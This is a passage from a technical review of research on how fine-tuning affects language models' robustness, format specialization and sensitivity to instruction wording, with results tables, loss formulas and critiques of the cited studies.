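Despite these losses, the fine-tuned commercial models were far more robust than RoBERTa-large. All three models scored between 92.5% and 92.6% on SNLI, so their out-of-distribution scores can be compared directly, without a trend line. On the harder group, GPT-4o-mini scored 17 points higher than RoBERTa-large and Gemini scored 23 points higher. Stacey and colleagues suggest that larger models and much more pretraining are likely reasons. Instruction tuning may also contribute, but the experiment can't isolate its effect.

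#### Choosing better training examples

The companies' services don't let customers change the loss or freeze weights, which rules out most published remedies. Stacey and colleagues instead changed the training data, replacing up to 15% of the 10,000 examples.

One method picks pairs on which a fine-tuned copy of the model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p(label) · ln p(label)

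The entropy is 1.08 if the model gives the three labels 40%, 35% and 25%, but only 0.11 if it gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. The method favours high-entropy pairs, which are more likely to be difficult or unusual.

For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the average on the harder group by 1.5 points over five runs. In a repeat with 20 runs, the gain was 0.9 points, which was statistically significant. Choosing pairs that the model got wrong didn't help, probably because many of them had bad labels. One of the researchers disagreed with the label on 54% of a sample of those pairs, compared with 24% for the uncertain pairs and 4% for ordinary SNLI data.

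Another approach replaces some of the SNLI pairs used for fine-tuning with pairs the model wrote itself. Short, simple pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the easier group to 83.3%, fully recovering the loss from fine-tuning, but slightly lowered its score on the harder group. Longer pairs that required combining several parts of the premise raised the harder-group average by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini, but Cohere's Command R lost 1.2 points with the same method.

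None of these changes restored the harder-group scores to their level before fine-tuning. The best method recovered about 28% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 26% of Gemini's. A developer who expects difficult, unfamiliar inputs may do better to keep the original model and put a few solved examples in its prompt, at least until someone tests how much of the loss comes from skipping the reasoning steps.

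### Why single-task training breaks other tasks

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's performance on tasks unrelated to its training data. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) traced much of this decline to what they call format specialization, in which a model learns to give every answer in the format of its training data.

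They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, with "True" and "False" as the possible answers. During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, each with one solved example in the prompt. After 300 updates, about 90% of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 updates, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

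The model learned the format before it learned the task. To show this, Wang and colleagues made a copy of RTE with shuffled labels. Nothing in the shuffled copy helps a model judge entailment, so all it can teach is to answer "True" or "False". They compared the direction in which each version of the data pushed the weights:

similarity = (g · g_format) / (|g| · |g_format|)

Here g is the gradient from the real data and g_format is the gradient from the shuffled data. The similarity was close to 1 at the start, so the model mostly learned the format in the first updates. By update 400, the similarity had fallen to around 0.2.

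Their remedy, ProMoT (Prompt Tuning with Model Tuning), has two stages. The developer first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. Training adjusts these vectors directly, and they don't correspond to real words. The developer then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt still attached. Since the soft prompt already produces the right format, the model's weights need to change less to produce it. For tasks with a different format, the developer removes the soft prompt and uses the fine-tuned model alone.

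The table compares ProMoT with standard fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that adds an ordinary solved example to each training prompt. Each test prompt contained one solved example, except on RTE.

| mT5 13B | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | With a solved example | ProMoT | ProMoT with a solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (training task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
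| CB (NLI) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 17.8 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| XSum summaries (ROUGE-2) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

An ordinary prompt did not protect the model, which failed completely at trivia, translation and summarization even when every training prompt included a solved example. Training the soft prompt and the model at the same time didn't work either, so the order of the two stages matters.

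ProMoT preserved the trivia score and slightly improved the summaries, but the already low translation score fell by about half. ProMoT also transferred less well than standard fine-tuning to CB, the other NLI dataset, unless the training prompts included a solved example. CB is so small that the 7-point gap between ProMoT and standard fine-tuning is a difference of four answers.

Mixing tasks also helps, which may partly explain why instruction tuning doesn't cause the same collapse. When Wang and colleagues trained mT5 on RTE and English–French translation together, without ProMoT, it scored 15.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 0.2% after RTE alone. Training on two formats stopped the model from answering "True" to every trivia question, but it still scored only 0.4 on summarization and 0.9 on German. With ProMoT, the same mixture raised German to 18.8, above the pretrained model's 4.0. An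 instruction mixture with dozens of formats should make a model even less likely to default to one, although this experiment didn't test that.

Format specialization is a different failure from the overlap heuristic. A model with format specialization may answer "True" to a trivia question, an obvious mistake because the model has stopped following the prompt. A model that relies on the overlap heuristic can use the right format but give the wrong label, such as "entailment" for a HANS pair whose premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. ProMoT addresses format specialization, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it on a challenge set.

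### Can instruction-tuned models do more than their base models?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes existing ones easier to use. The 90 models they tuned tended to do well on the same tasks that base models did well on when given solved examples in the prompt.

The clearest result comes from a set of tasks that were far from the tuning data, taken from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B couldn't beat chance on any of these tasks where the base model failed when given examples in its prompt. The two kinds of model also performed most similarly on these tasks. They differed more on the kinds of task included in the tuning data, as one would expect if the tuned model's advantage came largely from practice.

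Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested whether tuned models understand instructions for new tasks, separately from whether they can solve them. They trained some models to write solved examples of a task before answering, then removed the tuned model's own answer and gave only the examples to the base model. If the examples help the base model, the tuned model must have understood the instruction well enough to write relevant ones. The researchers report that the examples helped on new tasks too, which fits the idea that instruction tuning mostly teaches a model to recognize what the user wants.

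"Convergence" can suggest more than the evidence supports. The main statistic is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two models' scores order the tasks. If a base model scores 40%, 60% and 80% on three tasks and its tuned version scores 55%, 75% and 95%, the rank correlation is perfect even though the tuned model is 15 points better on every task. Whether a model beats chance is also a coarse measure, since 55% and 95% on a two-choice task both count as beating it.

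It is an open question whether the convergence extends to shortcuts. Comparing the HANS scores of base models given in-context examples with those of their instruction-tuned versions would help answer it.

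## How much does the wording of a prompt or instruction matter after training?

Changing the wording after training can lower a model's accuracy, even when the new instruction means the same thing. For the instruction-tuned models described below, new phrasings lowered performance by 2 to 6 points on average. If a developer trains and tests a model with the same template, the choice of template often matters little, and even a misleading one can work well.

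### Training with irrelevant and misleading templates

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked whether prompts help models the way instructions help people. If so, a model should learn NLI faster from a clear question than from an irrelevant remark about Japanese cooking. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories before running the main experiments.

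| Category | Example of the text between premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as |
| Extremely misleading | Is the sentiment positive? |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. |
| Empty | (no added words) |

They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model with each template and tested it with that same template. They drew four training sets of each size, ranging from 4 to 256 examples in total, not per class. The table shows median accuracy on RTE, with "yes" and "no" as the label words. T0 is the instruction-tuned version of T5.

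| Template | ALBERT, 32 examples | ALBERT, 128 | T5 3B, 32 | T5 3B, 128 | T0 3B, 32 | T0 3B, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 70.2 | 78.3 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| Irrelevant | 72.9 | 76.7 | 63.4 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 82.3 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.2 | 77.4 | 60.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
| Extremely misleading | 70.8 | 78.0 | 61.9 | 76.5 | 72.6 | 80.9 |
| Empty | 63.2 | 73.3 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.4 |

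With 32 examples, irrelevant templates did at least as well as instructive ones on all three models. Misleading templates sometimes hurt performance, but which kind hurt more depended on the model. ALBERT did worse with the moderately misleading templates and T0 with the extremely misleading ones. Only the empty templates were clearly worse on all three models.

Webson and Pavlick conclude that instructive and irrelevant templates made no practical difference for any model at any training size. T5 3B's median was 5 points higher with instructive templates at 128 examples, so the conclusion is too strong for that model. GPT-3, which they tested with 16 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, had a median of 65.3% with instructive templates and 61.0% with irrelevant ones. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but they ran each GPT-3 prompt only once, so the test could easily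 have missed a real effect.

Like most of the instructive templates, the irrelevant ones put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed this punctuation, ALBERT and T0 performed much worse with the irrelevant templates but not with the instructive ones. Even when a template is about zoning rather than entailment, the punctuation separates the hypothesis from the rest of the text and presents it as something to question.

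Another weakness is that they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from up to 30 epochs of training, then reported validation accuracy as the result. If both accuracies come from the same data, as seems likely, the scores are too high for every template. Choosing the best of many checkpoints could also hide some of the differences between templates.

### Leaving out the template

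Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, removed the template's words. Their "null prompt" contains only the input and a gap, such as the premise, the gap and the hypothesis. They kept the usual label words and trained on 16 examples per class (K = 16), with another 16 per class for deciding when to stop. The last column averages the eight tasks they report, some scored with F1 instead of accuracy. They left out two other tasks because every model performed close to chance on them.

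| Model and method | MNLI | RTE | BoolQ | SST-2 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, classifier head | 39.4 | 54.5 | 51.0 | 72.9 | 61.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, handwritten template | 66.5 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 92.6 | 72.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, null prompt | 61.6 | 54.6 | 59.9 | 83.8 | 69.9 |
| ALBERT, classifier head | 36.0 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 62.9 | 58.1 |
| ALBERT, handwritten template | 65.0 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 93.2 | 74.2 |
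| ALBERT, null prompt | 58.2 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 91.5 | 70.0 |

Removing the template, which leaves a null prompt, lowered average performance by 2 points for RoBERTa and 4 for ALBERT, far less than switching to a classifier head did. But RoBERTa on RTE and ALBERT on BoolQ did no better with a null prompt than with a classifier head.

These failures depend on how the model is trained as well as on the prompt. Logan and colleagues also tried updating only the bias terms, about 0.1% of the weights. For RoBERTa, this almost eliminated the drop in average score from using the null prompt instead of a template (72.5 versus 72.6), but for ALBERT it more than doubled the drop, to 9 points.

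The handwritten templates in the table came from earlier papers and may have been tuned on large validation sets. When Logan and colleagues wrote one prompt per task by intuition and didn't revise it, the results were noticeably worse, and null prompts outperformed the handwritten prompts on more tasks. A developer with no data for comparing templates may therefore do better with no template than with a first attempt.

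The position of the gap explains much of the difference between this result and the poor results for empty templates in the first table. Webson and Pavlick averaged over several arrangements, but when the gap came between premise and hypothesis, ALBERT learned nearly as fast as it did with an average instructive template. Logan and colleagues used that arrangement for NLI. They also found that the order mattered a lot on MNLI, but that a tiny development set was enough to choose a good order.

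### Does the model use the prompt's meaning?

These results weaken the claim that prompt-based fine-tuning works because the model understands the template as an instruction. A template is the same in every training example, so it can't help the model tell one example from another. It could still help by indicating the task, but the labelled examples do that too, so a good instruction may add little once there are enough of them.

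The choice of label words does matter, because they determine the model's starting guesses. When ALBERT was trained on 32 examples with the best instructive template, using "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment gave a median accuracy 22 points higher than using the same words reversed. With pairs such as "cat" and "dog", models often stayed below 60% accuracy even with 64 examples. Webson and Pavlick also found that a misleading template with "yes" and "no" often beat an instructive template with "cat" and "dog". A person who understood the instruction would need only a few examples to learn to answer "cat" for entailment.

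Models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", even though the two pairs mean roughly the same thing in this task, and the gap didn't close until 256 examples. The models were responding to particular words as well as to their meanings.

These results don't prove that models ignore the template. If they did, misleading templates would never do worse than instructive ones, but for most models at least one kind of misleading template did. Webson and Pavlick say this was true of every model, but their own significance tests showed no such difference for GPT-3 or the 770-million-parameter T5.

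T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, provides the strongest evidence against literal instruction-following. With no further training on NLI, it scored 78% on RTE when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper NLI question. RTE's sentences are all grammatical, so a model that answered the question as written would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. But T0++ was also the only model whose zero-shot accuracy was significantly higher with instructive templates than with every other category of template, so it used the instruction to some extent, even though it often got the right answer without it.

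Two of the moderately misleading templates ask whether the premise and hypothesis share many words, which is close to asking the model to use the lexical overlap heuristic. Training with them might make a model rely on that heuristic more, and RTE accuracy might not reveal this. Webson and Pavlick ran preliminary tests on HANS, where the template categories compared much as they did on RTE. A more direct test would compare accuracy on the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS for these two templates alone.

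### New phrasings for instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model is supposed to work with instructions that users write themselves. To test this, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 NLP graduate students write 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench. They compared these with instructions from each model's training data that suited the same type of task.

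The models came from the Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca families. Alpaca is a LLaMA model instruction-tuned on 52,000 examples. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy with familiar and new phrasings, followed by the drop on each type of task. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Model | Familiar | New | Drop | MMLU | BIG-bench, question answering | BIG-bench, two classes | BIG-bench, several classes |
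|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 14.0 |

The average drop across the five models is 3.8 points. Sun and colleagues report an average of more than five points, and 6.9 for Flan-T5 11B, but these figures don't match their detailed results. A few large drops in classification account for much of the average, while MMLU accuracy barely changed for most models.

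The average also understates what an individual user might experience. On BIG-bench question answering, Flan-T5 11B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across familiar phrasings and 8.5 across new ones. Larger models were no less affected, at least among Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

Some of the drop could come from the quality of the instructions. The developers of the training collections may have chosen phrasings that work well, whereas the students wrote theirs without trying them on the models. Researchers could check this by instruction-tuning a model on the students' phrasings and seeing whether the ranking reverses.

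A further experiment suggests that familiarity matters in itself. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 11B did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but new instruction. But the wrong instruction asked for the same type of output, so the model may have recognised the format and worked out the task from the input.

Sun and colleagues also used the model's internal vectors to measure how far each new instruction was from the nearest familiar one. The new MMLU instructions were the closest to familiar ones, which could explain the small drop on that benchmark. But across individual instructions, distance predicted the drop in performance only weakly (p = 0.08).

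Adding one solved example to the prompt narrowed the gap slightly, which makes sense because the example shows the model what to do however the instruction is worded. Sun and colleagues cite similar findings for an instruction-tuned T5, which was fairly robust to paraphrases and missing words when the prompt contained examples, but sensitive to these changes when it didn't.

### Training a model to treat paraphrases alike

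To reduce the gap, Sun and colleagues add a penalty for giving different output distributions when two instructions mean the same thing:

L = L_CE + λ · KL(reference, paraphrase)

L_CE is again the cross-entropy, and the second term is the KL divergence between the model's predictions under a reference instruction and under a GPT-4 paraphrase of it. λ is set to 0.8.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes". The reference instruction gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, but the paraphrase gives 40% and 60%. Measured from the reference, the divergence is

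0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.6) ≈ 0.33

The cross-entropy for the paraphrase is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, so the total loss is 0.92 + 0.8 · 0.33 ≈ 1.18. If training raises the probability of "yes" to 70% under the paraphrase, the divergence falls to 0.03 and the total loss to 0.38.

The divergence measures only agreement. If the model assigned "no" a 90% probability under both instructions, the divergence would be zero even if "no" were wrong, so the loss still needs the cross-entropy term.

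Sun and colleagues froze the model and trained only a soft prompt with the penalty, as in the first stage of ProMoT, which also trains only a soft prompt. On BIG-bench, this raised accuracy with new phrasings from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 3B and from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca 7B, and hardly changed accuracy with familiar ones. Without the penalty, the soft prompt gained at most 0.3 points on either benchmark, so training on paraphrases alone wasn't enough. Updating all the weights was worse, and with the penalty it lowered Flan-T5's accuracy with new phrasings to 43.1%.

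Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compare the model's internal vectors instead of its outputs. For each training example, they create a positive partner with a paraphrased instruction and the same input and answer. A negative partner has the same instruction but a different input and answer. The loss is low when the example's vector h is closer to the positive partner than to the negatives:

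L = −ln( e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) )

Here sim is cosine similarity and τ is 0.05. With a single negative partner, the loss is 0.13 if the similarity is 0.9 to the positive partner and 0.8 to the negative one, and 0.69 if the two similarities are equal. The negative partners stop the model from lowering the loss by giving every example with the same instruction nearly the same vector. Training also includes the ordinary loss on the answers.

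Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca this way on 25 datasets from the FLAN collection. They tested it on ten GLUE datasets, using instructions that were misspelled, had words substituted, were followed by a random string, or were paraphrased. Some of the tools they used to edit the instructions, such as TextFooler, are also used in adversarial attacks on inputs. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher on average than after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data, and it varied less between instructions. The model had already trained on the GLUE tasks, so the experiment tests new wording for known tasks and doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to new ones.

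### When does single-task fine-tuning reduce sensitivity?

Most developers who fine-tune a model for one task use a single fixed instruction and no special loss. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested how this affects five models that were already instruction-tuned: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The models learned to judge whether a passage answers a search query by training on 10,000 pairs from the MS MARCO dataset. They then ranked passages for new queries. Choi scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which rewards placing the most relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. Choi repeated the test with ten paraphrased instructions that differed from the training instruction. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores, shown here on a 100-point scale.

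| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller Qwen3 models much less sensitive to phrasing, whichever instruction Choi used for training. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored between 20.0 and 47.5 depending on the phrasing. After training with the short instruction, it scored at least 48.0 with every phrasing.

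The training instruction affected Qwen3 8B's sensitivity, which fell with the short instruction and rose with the detailed one. Neither change was statistically reliable by itself, but the difference between them was (1.03 points, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 1.73). This difference appeared in all three training runs, and another instruction with explicit criteria gave almost the same result. For Gemma, the difference was in the same direction but smaller and statistically uncertain. Mistral showed no difference.

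Qwen3 8B's extra sensitivity to phrasing may have arisen because the model came to depend on some of the detail in its training prompt. After training with the detailed instruction, its score on a very short evaluation instruction fell from 70.2 to 69.0, while its score on a longer one rose from 71.9 to 74.5. This explanation is a guess, because the training instructions differed in both length and content.

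The scoring method can also change the conclusion. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to judge whether products match a shopper's query, then either let it write its answer or compared the probabilities of the two possible labels. With written answers, sensitivity to wording appeared to rise after training, from 1.21 to 1.41 or 1.71 points, depending on the training instruction. With label probabilities, it went from 1.36 to 1.19 or 1.38. Over 99% of the written answers were valid, so invalid answers can't explain the discrepancy. But the changes are small and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them, so they may be noise.

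### Why the results don't conflict

Webson and Pavlick trained a new copy of the model for each template and tested it with that same template. Sun and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the wording at test time. The choice of template can therefore make little difference to how well a model learns a task from labels, even though changing the wording afterwards lowers accuracy.

Choi's product-search experiment allows both comparisons within one model because the ten test instructions included the two used for training. The table shows accuracy with written answers, and the last column averages the scores for the eight instructions not used for training.

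| Training instruction | Tested with instruction 1 | Tested with instruction 10 | Other eight instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Instruction 1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Instruction 10 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 66.5 |

When the test wording matched the training wording, accuracy was about the same for the two training instructions (70.3% and 69.6%). It was about 3 points lower with the eight other instructions, although the untrained model had done about as well with those as with the training instructions. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning was therefore lost with these paraphrases.

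Familiarity explains only part of that gap. Instruction 1 worked 1.5 points better for the model trained on it than for the model trained on instruction 10, and instruction 10 worked 1.3 points better for its own model. The accuracies before fine-tuning are all multiples of 1/600, so the test set probably has 600 pairs, and 1.5 points is about nine pairs.
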